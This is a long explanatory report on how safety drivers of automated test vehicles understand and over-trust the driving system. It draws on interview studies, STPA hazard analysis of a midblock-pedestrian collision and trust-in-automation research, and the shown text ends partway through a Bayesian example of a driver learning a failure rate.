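# Safety drivers' understanding of automated driving limits, and over-trust in test vehicles

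## What a safety driver does and needs to know

Companies employ safety drivers to supervise automated vehicles during testing and to take control when needed. While the vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) is engaged, it steers, accelerates and brakes, and the safety driver watches from behind the wheel. Companies also call these workers test operators, safety operators or safety monitors, and industry standards use the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The job became widely known in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

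A safety driver's job consists almost entirely of watching, and how closely the driver watches depends partly on what they believe about the ADS. A driver who does not know the system's limits may conclude that it needs little watching, which is dangerous.

### The task

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme that writes voluntary guidance, says the driver must anticipate a failure and control the vehicle if one occurs (AVSC, 2019). To anticipate a failure, the driver has to follow the road and the behaviour of the ADS at the same time. If a cyclist is waiting at the edge of a junction, for example, the driver has to see the cyclist, guess whether they will pull out and how the car would respond, and decide whether to intervene.

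Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. All had supervised cars that could handle most urban driving unaided. Their main responsibility was to assess risk in real time, judge whether the car could cope, and take over before the danger arrived. A driver who waits until the car has clearly made a mistake may be too late, and one interviewee pointed out that some situations develop too fast for any takeover to change the outcome.

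A safety driver takes over by braking, pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel. In the systems that 23 of the 26 drivers had worked with, the automation then shut down and left all the driving to the human. The vehicle also records the takeover, and engineers study the record to find defects. AVSC calls safe operation the driver's "sole responsibility", but the Chinese drivers had to balance safety against the quality of these data. One driver's company wanted its staff to intervene later, because an early takeover prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done. Another driver's supervisor demanded a takeover at the first sign of trouble and forbade anyone to test the car's limits. The drivers said they ignored such guidance in an emergency and took over.

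Some safety drivers work alone, while others ride with one or more engineers. AVSC recommends at least two people on board during early testing, with a clear division of labour, so that the driver can concentrate on safety. The crew also takes notes on the trip and documents any system behaviour that worries them. Several companies in China gave their drivers further duties, including recording data, helping with debugging and maintaining hardware.

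The work is tiring. Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may have been unwilling to admit to lapses.

### Why a vehicle built to drive itself needs a supervisor

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) summarises the scheme. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the human watches the road throughout and remains the driver. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task but may ask the human to step in. A Level 4 system does not need the human to step in. If it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a safe state, for instance by pulling over. Systems at these three levels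 work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they were designed. A Level 5 system is not limited to such a domain.

An automation level describes what the finished system is supposed to do. The developer of a Level 4 prototype has not yet established that the car does this, and testing on public roads is part of how the developer finds out. For that reason, SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) addresses the training of test drivers for Levels 3, 4 and 5. At the time of the interviews, Chinese law required a human supervisor in every public road test, whatever the level.

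The Level 3 request and the Level 4 safe stop both depend on the ADS detecting that something is wrong. An ADS that has failed to register a pedestrian detects no problem and keeps driving as before. This is a silent failure, an error that comes with no warning to the driver, and in a prototype the person in the seat may be the only remaining safeguard. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) notes that drivers typically cannot predict when they will have to take control.

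AVSC warns that as the software improves and errors become rarer, test drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches between errors. It advises companies to hire people who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it, and who expect the vehicle to fail.

Private owners of cars with Level 2 driver assistance also supervise automation, and much of the research on trust in automated driving concerns people like them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes owners who are legally responsible for the car but have little training and no clearly defined role. Some use the system in unsafe settings because they are inexperienced or unsure of its limits. The Chinese safety drivers, by contrast, trained for weeks or months and had to pass assessments before they could start.

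Findings about owners apply only in part to safety drivers. Both have to monitor a machine that mostly works, but safety drivers have more training, more at stake and a less predictable machine. An owner buys a released product and can leave the assistance switched off, whereas a safety driver works through assigned missions, partly to expose faults, in a vehicle whose software is unfinished and changes often. The Chinese companies took accident rate most seriously when judging their drivers, and eight of the 26 drivers said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. Safety drivers also lost points on their personal licences for traffic violations that the ADS alone had caused.

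### Beliefs, trust and behaviour

A driver's mental model of an automated driving system is their working beliefs about what it does, when it fails and whether it will warn them. In *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, Liu and Hiraoka (2019) describe drivers as using this model to predict what the vehicle will do, comparing the prediction with what happens, and revising the model.

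Trust is the expectation that the system will handle a situation safely. Liu and Hiraoka separate it from reliance, which is the behaviour that expresses it. In their account, over-trust occurs when the driver trusts the system and the system cannot do what the situation demands. Over-reliance is the behaviour of leaving to the system what it cannot safely do. Trust calibration means both the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability and the process that produces this match. Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails.

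For example, a test car may approach a plank lying flat in its lane. The car's radar often misses low objects, so a driver who believes it detects anything solid has a faulty mental model. The driver trusts the car to brake, and this is over-trust because the car will not brake. If the driver also keeps both feet still and lets the car run on, that is over-reliance. A driver with the same false belief who keeps a foot over the brake out of habit over-trusts the car without over-relying on it. After hitting the plank, the driver may still trust the car to follow traffic but brake manually for debris, an adjustment called calibration.

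A colleague in an identical car knows all about the radar but has stopped scanning the road surface after months without any debris. Because of this complacency, the colleague's car hits the plank too. Telling the driver about the radar would have helped only in the first car.

Collision reports seldom show which of the two happened. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* lists over-reliance as one of four main causes of poor alertness, alongside passive fatigue, distraction and prolonged driving. A late takeover alone is therefore weak evidence of what the driver believed.

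### What an adequate mental model contains

AVSC asks companies to teach drivers how the ADS detects and responds to objects, plans, and carries out the driving task. It also wants drivers to know the operational design domain, the maturity of the technology and the aim of the test. This means that a safety driver should be able to answer roughly these questions on the road:

- What can the vehicle sense at the moment? Liu and Hiraoka give the example of automatic emergency braking: raindrops and snowflakes reflect the waves of a radar and can produce false detections, while glare and shadow disturb a camera. A driver who knows which sensors the vehicle depends on can tell when a change in the weather has changed what it detects.
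- What does it predict about other road users? A car that detects a pedestrian correctly can still mispredict where the pedestrian will walk. AVSC mentions aggressive drivers and pedestrians among the encounters that may challenge an ADS.
- What can it do, and what will it tend to do? Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, also slows a car down, but Liu and Hiraoka point out that its purpose is to spare the driver effort and that it may not stop the car in an emergency. Habits matter as well as abilities. Chinese drivers reported that very cautious software made their cars slow and quick to stop, so that they had to watch for vehicles about to hit them from behind.
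- Will it give a warning? The answer may be yes for a fault that the system can detect, such as a dead sensor, and no for an object that it never registered.
- Who has to act? The driver must know at every moment whether the ADS is engaged, and in a crew of two, which person has which task.

The last two questions are easy to neglect because a driver can learn a lot about sensors without learning the answer to either. A driver who knows that the camera works poorly in low sun still has a reason to look away if they assume the car will alert them when this happens.

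### Limitations that nobody has found yet

A limitation is a situation that the ADS cannot handle reliably, whether or not its developers know of it. The weak radar in the plank example comes from a driver interviewed by Chu and colleagues. The driver's company had told its drivers that the radar often missed low objects. A developer can teach this limitation in a course, though the same driver said it is hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appears.

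Other limitations are unknown to everyone. Several of the Chinese drivers said that after some software updates, the engineers could describe the new version only roughly and could not say when it might malfunction. One recalled a version full of strange problems that the engineers could not explain. Another almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had just wrongly declared fixed. After each change to the software or hardware, the drivers had to form a new mental model of the system with no correct answer to check it against, and they learned how it behaved by driving it in traffic.

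Developers know some things about their systems that they never tell the safety drivers. Most of the interviewed drivers said that their companies had not explained in depth how the technology worked. One said the company thought it was enough for them to drive the car safely.

Unknown limitations also complicate the idea of over-trust. Liu and Hiraoka argue that neither the driver nor the vehicle can observe over-trust directly as it happens. Judging it takes a third party who knows both the driver's state of trust and the system's functional limits. The manufacturer of a finished product might come close to knowing those limits, but a prototype may have faults that no one knows about because testing has yet to expose them. A safety driver may therefore believe the same things as the engineers and still over-trust the car. Specific knowledge gives no protection against such faults, so the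 driver has to fall back on AVSC's general advice to expect failure.

### Where safety drivers work in 2026

Robotaxi companies employ safety drivers directly or through contractors. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses test drivers employed by Transdev, a transport operator. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel, but its test drivers also work in Toyota Highlander SUVs fitted with sensors. A safety driver needs to be able to reach the brake, accelerator and steering wheel, so in an ordinary car they sit in the driver's seat.

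A fleet often stops using safety drivers when its developer is confident enough to remove them. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro tested their joint robotaxi with a driver behind the wheel from December 2025, obtained a Californian permit for driverless testing in May 2026, and then began driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*.

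Cosmin-Spanoche describes automated trucking operations in which an onboard safety driver works with a remote fleet operations centre and, in some cases, a second person on board called a safety operator. The driver may drive the truck manually to the start of its operational design domain, then hand over to the ADS. Cosmin-Spanoche expected legal and regulatory requirements to keep safety drivers in trucks even after testing. Under AVSC's guidance, safety drivers should hold a licence for the class of vehicle under test, so the safety driver of an automated bus would need to be a licensed bus driver.

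The job also carries physical risks. In late summer 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers over 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving. Transdev accounted for 11 in 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a Waymo vehicle braked inexplicably. Zoox drivers described cars that braked hard for nonexistent debris, and others that stopped abruptly when the automated system shut itself down. Some told TechCrunch that the hard braking was still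 happening in July 2026.

Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had covered in testing. The injury records are not enough to determine how dangerous the work is. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that they are incomplete because OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries, and Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* links the rise in injuries to companies driving more test miles as they entered new cities.

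These injuries also do not show that the drivers over-trusted their vehicles. Most discussion of safety drivers concerns cars that fail to brake when they should, an error that an attentive driver can make up for. When a car brakes for debris that does not exist, nothing on the road warns the driver, and even one who is watching closely may feel the jolt before there is anything to correct.

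## How a mistaken belief about the system leads to less watching

A safety driver who believes that a test car can handle pedestrians may not be looking when it fails to brake for one in its path. Engineers can trace how such a belief could lead to a collision by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a system could cause harm. STPA suits test driving because analysts include people in the model alongside software and hardware.

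### Accidents as failures of control

Older hazard analysis methods, such as fault tree analysis, identify component failures that could combine to cause an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that these methods miss accidents in which every component worked as designed. One of their examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers did not deploy. Because the reversers had worked on every earlier landing, the pilots assumed they would work again and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power instead accelerated the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

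In STPA, safety is a matter of control. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and chooses its next action with the help of a process model, which is its picture of what the process is doing. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, notes that for a human controller this picture is usually called a mental model. The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
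2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with which feedback.
3. For each control action, they ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to perform it, to perform it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each answer is an unsafe control action.
4. They write loss scenarios that explain why a controller might act in that way.

The analyst considers mental models in the fourth step. According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller's model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late, missing or was never designed into the system, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. They add that training, procedures and past experience shape how people decide. They also warn against listing single factors, such as "driver distracted", as scenarios. A scenario must explain how the distraction arose and how it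 led to the unsafe action.

### What the person believed, and why

The handbook gives analysts little help with people, as Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) complain in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*. Several researchers have tried to fill this gap. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, added guidance on the human controller and the surrounding organisation. France (2017) wrote *Engineering for humans*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which presents the extension that Phillips and colleagues describe as popular. The extension aims to explain why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in the conference paper *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to the attempts by the pilots of Air France flight 447 to recover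 from a stall.

An analyst using France's extension asks how the operator chose the action, what the operator knew or believed about the system, and how they came to believe it. These beliefs can be about the system's state (is the automation on?), its behaviour (will it brake?) or the environment (is anyone in the way?).

France developed the method on an automated parking system, in a project between MIT and General Motors. In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) analyse why a driver might not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may think the system is on when it has switched itself off, think it will brake automatically, or not realise that the obstacle is in the car's path.

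Green and colleagues also compared four versions of the system, from one that only steered to one that detected obstacles as well. The number of unsafe control actions they found rose from 5 to 28 for the computer, but only from 42 to 44 for the driver. Giving tasks to the computer added new possible errors without removing many of the driver's.

### A pedestrian crossing midblock

The same analysis works for a safety driver and a pedestrian who crosses midblock (between junctions and away from any marked crossing). The loss is the pedestrian's death or injury. The hazard is that the car fails to keep an adequate minimum distance from pedestrians. This wording comes from a study of a Level 4 vehicle by Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*.

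In the control structure, the safety driver is the controller and the vehicle, driven by its ADS, is the controlled process. The driver can brake, steer or accelerate, and gets feedback from the road scene, the vehicle's motion and the display. The unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the ADS fails to yield to a pedestrian crossing midblock.

The ADS is also a controller, and its error has a similar structure. *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) analyses a driverless shuttle whose path planner does not brake for an obstacle because the object-classification software never reported it. If the test car fails in this way, it will not brake for the pedestrian, and its display will show no fault because the system has not detected one.

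The driver believes that the system handles pedestrians and that they therefore don't need to watch closely. The system may in fact handle most pedestrians, because it may yield reliably at marked crossings, where it meets most of them, but the driver has assumed it does so everywhere. A driver has a lot to watch, including the cars behind, so it is reasonable to pay less attention to whatever the ADS seems to do well.

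The belief could have arisen in at least three ways. The simplest is that nobody taught the driver about the limitation, either because the company left it out of the course or its engineers had not discovered it. In the handbook's terms, the information this controller (the driver) needed did not exist.

Alternatively, the driver may have trained in a simulator where the simulated car always yielded, which was accurate feedback about the simulator but misleading about the real car. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator. The software left out the slight downward pitch that an aircraft makes as it stops, so the pilots braked harder and for longer than they would in flight. They were responding to a missing movement, not to a record that overstated reliability, so the case supports only the general point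 that people adapt to what a simulator leaves out. Simulated drives can also make a system seem less reliable than it is. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) acknowledges that failures are more frequent in its training than in real driving.

The driver's earlier drives may also have been uneventful. A driver who has watched the car yield to hundreds of people has good evidence about how it handles the situations in those drives, but very little about midblock crossings. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar habit in their analysis of truck drivers at a Dutch port. In one of their scenarios, drivers ignore diversion signs and head for a closed terminal because they could queue outside it in the past.

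### From the belief to the lost seconds

A driver who holds this belief looks at the road less often or for shorter periods. This does no harm as long as the car yields, but if it fails to, the driver notices the pedestrian later and has less time to recognise the error and brake.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane 50 metres ahead and stays there. The driver takes one second to press the brake after seeing the pedestrian, and the car then brakes hard, slowing at 7 metres per second squared. Reacting and braking take about 28 metres. The car covers the other 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the driver must look up within that time to stop before reaching the pedestrian. A driver who looks up after 2 seconds will hit the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. A driver who looks up after 2.6 seconds will hit them at full speed, just as the driver's foot reaches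 the brake.

A driver who is watching the road can still react too late if they wait for the car to act. An ADS that brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, would start to slow about 32 metres before the pedestrian. A driver who waits until that point has about a third of a second to decide that the car will not brake. In their parking analysis, Green and colleagues note that a driver who knows the system is on, sees the obstacle and knows the car has not yet reacted may still be waiting for it to act.

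The delay is worse for a driver who expects a warning, and much of the work on takeovers assumes that one will come. Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, model an automated car that reaches its limits on a motorway with missing lane markings and uses a sound and a visual message to tell the driver to take over. They consider that the driver may overestimate what the system can do and respond too late, in which case the car falls back to keeping its lane and stopping at the roadside. *UniSTPA* (2025) lists reasons a takeover prompt might come late, including slow communication and badly chosen decision thresholds.

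When the system fails silently, it neither prompts the driver nor stops the car, and the display looks the same as on a clear road. Leveson and Thomas point out that missing feedback is especially dangerous when a controller assumes a default value in its place. A driver who expects a warning assumes by default that all is well, so each second without one seems to confirm that the car has seen the pedestrian. Watching the display more closely would not help, because the error shows only in the road scene and the car's motion, which the driver has to compare without being prompted.

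Green and colleagues distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who believes they do not know, and note that the second belief may trigger a check. Doubt is safer than confidence here because a safety driver who is unsure whether the system has detected a pedestrian has a reason to cover the brake, even if they have never heard of the limitation.

Watching less can also keep a driver from correcting the mistaken belief. A test car that fails to yield to some pedestrians has probably braked late for others. A driver who is watching sees these near misses and revises the belief, but one who looks up only after the car has stopped misses the late braking and sees another successful stop.

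### The same collision with a correct belief

Now suppose the driver knows the car might not yield to a pedestrian crossing midblock but has stopped watching closely, like the driver in the plank example who knew about the radar. They do not see the pedestrian until it is too late.

On this attention path, the driver wrongly assumes that the road is as empty as it was when they last looked, but has no false belief about how the ADS behaves. On the belief path, the driver makes the same mistake about the road because they think the ADS does not need close supervision. STPA can account for both paths. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who ignore correct feedback because they are busy with another task, and the prompts in France's extension cover fatigue and workload.

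Observing drivers may be no better than reading a collision report for telling whether trust in the car or boredom led them to watch less. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a test-track study in which people in semi-automated cars turned their heads away and did tasks such as reading significantly more than a control group. Trust, boredom or both could explain this behaviour.

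The paths call for different safety requirements. Khastgir derives a test criterion by negating the false belief, and the same method works here. If the harmful belief is that the ADS yields to every pedestrian, the requirement is that no safety driver shall believe this when a shift begins. A supervisor can check this by asking the driver. On the attention path, the driver would pass that check, so the requirement has to cover where the driver looks and for how long.

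| Why the driver brakes too late | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|
| Nobody taught the limitation | The company tells drivers about each known limitation before they supervise that software version, and checks that they understood |
| The simulated car always yielded | Simulator sessions include failures to yield, some without any warning |
| Earlier drives were uneventful | Drivers learn of errors from the whole fleet, not only from their own trips |
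| The driver expects a warning | Drivers can name errors that the ADS will not announce |
| The driver knows the limitation but stops watching | The operation limits time at the wheel, detects when the driver looks away, and restores attention or stops the car |

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* proposes a monitoring system that combines driver and vehicle data and can trigger a warning when attention falls. An expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that, because attention naturally declines during passive supervision, designers should either monitor and manage the driver's engagement or depend less on the driver. A developer testing a prototype can do little to reduce that dependence.

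Eye-tracking and training cannot replace each other. An eye-tracking camera will not raise an alarm if the driver is watching a pedestrian but waiting for the car to brake, and a lesson about midblock crossings will not wake a tired driver.

In practice the two paths can overlap. Phillips and colleagues criticise France's three questions because what people believe affects what they do, so an answer to one question often answers the others. A driver whose attention lapsed a few times without consequence may conclude that close watching was never necessary. Some late interventions fit neither path. Green and colleagues consider drivers who do not know that they can brake while the system is on, or who try to switch it off instead. A safety driver who delays because the company wants better data may be alert and well informed.

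### Published analyses of test driving

The closest published analysis to this example is *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, from the University of Warwick, which applies STPA to the safety driver of a Level 4 prototype. In its main example, the ADS is off, and the driver does not brake as the vehicle enters an area with a lower speed limit. The display wrongly shows that the ADS is on, so the driver believes that it is on and will slow the vehicle.

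The Warwick researchers turn each such chain into a test. In the test for this chain, the vehicle approaches a 30 mph sign at 50 mph, and engineers switch on the indicator light for an ADS that is not running. The driver passes the test if he or she does not believe the ADS is running. The analysis produced 635 test scenarios, of which 276 involve the brake pedal and 124 the steering wheel. The researchers recommend regular psychological counselling for the drivers, so that being deceived in tests does not affect their everyday driving.

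Like the midblock example, this analysis links an unsafe action to a belief and the belief to a reason, but the reason is different. A false display gives the driver a mistaken belief about the state of the ADS at that moment, and repairing the display removes the problem. Missing training leaves the driver mistaken about what the ADS can do, even when every instrument is correct.

Other analyses come close to this subject but do not cover it. Graubohm and colleagues identified 14 unsafe control actions relevant to their pedestrian hazard, but they concentrated on conditions around the vehicle and chose not to examine errors by the remote human operator in their model. Khastgir's shuttle analysis derived more than 3,000 test scenarios from 12 control actions, and its worked example treats software as the controller. Monkhouse developed a hazard analysis for control shared between a driver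 and automation, and tried it on a highly automated vehicle with engineers from Oxbotica. Patel and colleagues left STPA for future work.

Waymo has used STPA to design procedures for its test track, where crews stage situations that demand urgent evasive manoeuvres. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes fixed roles for drivers, co-drivers and test coordinators, and a meeting before each test to review the plan. Unlike a safety driver in city traffic, a driver in such a test knows roughly what is about to happen. Montes, who applied STPA to a US Air Force product test, argues that testing creates hazards separate from those of the finished product. A safety driver's trust in unfinished software is a plausible example of such a hazard.

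None of the worked examples in these vehicle analyses traces a safety driver's missed intervention to a lack of training or to a simulator. The links from training to belief in the midblock example therefore rest on Leveson and Thomas's general statement that training and experience shape decisions. These links are reasonable hypotheses, but they need support from studies of drivers.

### Possible causes, unknown frequencies

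An STPA can show that a chain of events is possible and that nothing in the design or procedures prevents it. This is enough to justify a requirement. A company does not need to know how often drivers misjudge midblock crossings before teaching them about the problem.

The method does not estimate how often the chain occurs. Engineers can calculate probabilities from a fault tree when they know how often each component fails at random. Leveson and Thomas object that this calculation has no sound basis for software and people, because neither fails at random in this sense. In Leveson's approach, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not on the probability of failures. This avoids false precision, but a company cannot tell from it whether false beliefs or lapses of attention cause more missed interventions.

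The counts in these studies do not measure how often safety drivers make each kind of error. The 276 of 635 Warwick scenarios that involve the brake pedal are combinations the analysts wrote down, so they do not show that 43 per cent of safety drivers' errors involve braking.

An STPA can be systematic and still be incomplete. Graubohm and colleagues stress that the analysts must first supply the hazards, and that STPA then finds their causes, much as a fault tree does. If the analysts forget one kind of dangerous behaviour, they will also miss the unsafe control actions that lead to it. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, and many more. However, Leveson devised the method, and in 2026 she still described scientific evaluations of the new tools as beginning.

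An analyst can also write a convincing scenario for almost any belief. "The driver trusted the car because the simulator always yielded" and "the driver distrusted the car because the simulator failed so often" are both plausible, but they call for opposite changes to the simulator. To choose between them, the analyst needs to find out what drivers believe after training and observe where they look once the car is driving itself.

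## How trust comes to match or exceed what the system can do

Researchers studied trust in automation in cockpits, on ships and in process plants long before companies put safety drivers in test cars. Automated driving researchers adopted many concepts and questionnaires from that earlier work, including the distinction between trusting a system and relying on it.

### Relying too much or too little

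In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use means voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

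Disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers did not consider how rare the real danger is. Suppose a warning catches every hazard but also sounds in one of every 100 harmless encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 is hazardous, about ten of every eleven warnings are false, and people soon start ignoring them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from research that found both misuse and disuse to be frequent.

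The terms misuse, disuse and abuse need some adjustment for test driving. Safety drivers on assigned missions have little say in whether the ADS is on, but they control how closely they watch, so misuse mostly means watching too little. Disuse means taking over needlessly, which deprives the engineers of data. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation. The safety driver's job is partly a by-product, since it includes whatever the software cannot yet do, but a company that plans the job around human attention is not abusing automation in their sense.

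Over-trust is only one route to misuse. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists three errors. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise they can choose between automated and manual control, like a driver who does not know that they can brake while the system is on. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how well one of the options would turn out, like a driver who thinks the car yields to everyone. In an action error, the operator knowingly picks the worse option, like a driver who knows the car does not yield to everyone but reads messages anyway. The scheme does not cover a bored driver whose attention drifts, because that driver has not made a decision.

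### What it means for trust to fit the system

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on the subject and tried to reconcile its conflicting findings. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the intention to rely on the automation. That intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, so two drivers with equal trust may behave differently.

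Lee and See call trust that falls short of a system's capability distrust, the opposite of over-trust. Besides calibration, they describe two more properties of trust, resolution and specificity.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A driver with poor resolution trusts a barely working prototype almost as much as a mature one. This matters because test software changes often, and the driver may watch hardly any more closely when it gets much worse.

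Specificity is how much a driver's trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the car's lane keeping but not its response to pedestrians. With high temporal specificity, their trust would also fall when low sun shone into the camera and recover once the car turned away from it.

A driver's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be far too high in the situations where the system fails. Suppose a test car fails in one encounter in 1,000, and that all its failures involve pedestrians crossing midblock, who make up 2 per cent of encounters. The car then fails with one midblock pedestrian in 20. A driver who expects one failure in 1,000 everywhere is right about the average but underestimates the failure rate with midblock pedestrians by a factor of 50.

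Studying over-trust in safety drivers therefore means asking how they assess the car's trustworthiness, as well as whether they trust it too much. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) focuses on this assessment, which comes before trust. Trust is well founded only if the assessment is accurate, and an overestimate can reduce vigilance and oversight.

### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir's widely used 2015 model of trust in automation has three layers, which Ferronato (2022) describes in *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*. Dispositional trust reflects lasting traits such as age and personality, and it does not change while someone is using the system. Situational trust varies with the person's state, such as stress or tiredness, and with the surroundings, such as task complexity. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience.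 Initial learned trust exists before a person first uses the system and is based on similar technology they have known, while dynamic learned trust develops during use.

Of these layers, a company can take disposition into account only when hiring, and AVSC advises avoiding the "naively confident". Training and driving change learned trust, but a new safety driver already has some, perhaps from years of using cruise control in their own car. Ferronato surveyed and interviewed people and found that their trust in automated vehicles was related to whether they had adopted cruise control. The study does not establish that using cruise control raised their trust, since people who like technology may be more likely both to use it and to trust automated vehicles.

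Lee and See classify trust by the kind of information it is based on. This can be information about the automation's performance (what it does and how reliably it has done it), its process (how it works), or its purpose (why its designers built it). Liu and Hiraoka use these categories to distinguish types of over-trust. For example, a driver over-trusts the system's process by relying on lane keeping where the markings have worn away, without knowing that the system needs to see them.

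Most of the Chinese safety drivers had received no detailed explanation of the technology, so their trust must have rested largely on performance, meaning what they had watched the car do. Lee and See report from research on trust between people that trust with a single basis can be volatile, while trust with several is more stable. A driver who knows only how the car has performed cannot tell which untried situations it will handle poorly, but one who also knows that it detects objects by radar can work out some of them.

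However, trust can also start from what people are told about a system. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See describe, operators who had read an account of what the automation was for started with strong faith in its purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. A recruit who has heard that a car will soon drive itself could start the same way.

### How trust changes with experience

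People usually have to rely on automation to see how it performs, and what they see changes their trust. Someone who distrusts a system leaves it off and learns little more about it. Lee and See argue that small differences in initial trust can therefore grow until one operator uses full automation and another uses full manual control.

A safety driver cannot leave the system off but can still come to trust it too much. Operators may check automation less often when they trust it highly, and Lee and See point out that their trust may then keep growing even if occasional faults occur.

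When people notice a fault, their trust falls gradually, and it recovers gradually if the fault was temporary. If the fault is lasting, such as a software bug, trust declines until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. The predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. In some experiments, a small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. People will even rely on faulty automation if they learned about the fault in advance. This is useful for a safety driver only if they also prepare to intervene where the fault occurs.

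Early experience has lasting effects on trust, which holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. This is a problem in test driving, where a software update can make a reliable car worse overnight. The driver's trust will lag behind the change because it carries over from the old version.

Most of these findings come from systems that failed far more often than a modern test car. Lee and See cite estimates that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below 90, 70 or 60 per cent, depending on the system. A car that mishandled one encounter in ten would probably not be on a public road. In *The More You Know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019) wrote that researchers still did not fully understand how trust builds up and changes during use.

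### A simple learning model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how a sensible person could reach the wrong belief from real experience. It is not a finding about drivers.

Suppose a test car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with other road users. Ana, a new safety driver, supervises it through 200 encounters. The chance that she sees no failure is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent. Most new drivers would therefore finish this period without seeing the car fail.

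Suppose that before her first drive Ana considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' rule then puts her estimate of the failure rate at (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *n* encounters with *f* failures. With no failures in 200 encounters, her estimate is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. The true rate is 0.1 per cent, so her estimate is about five times too high. She does not over-trust the system after a clean record because she allows for how short that record is.

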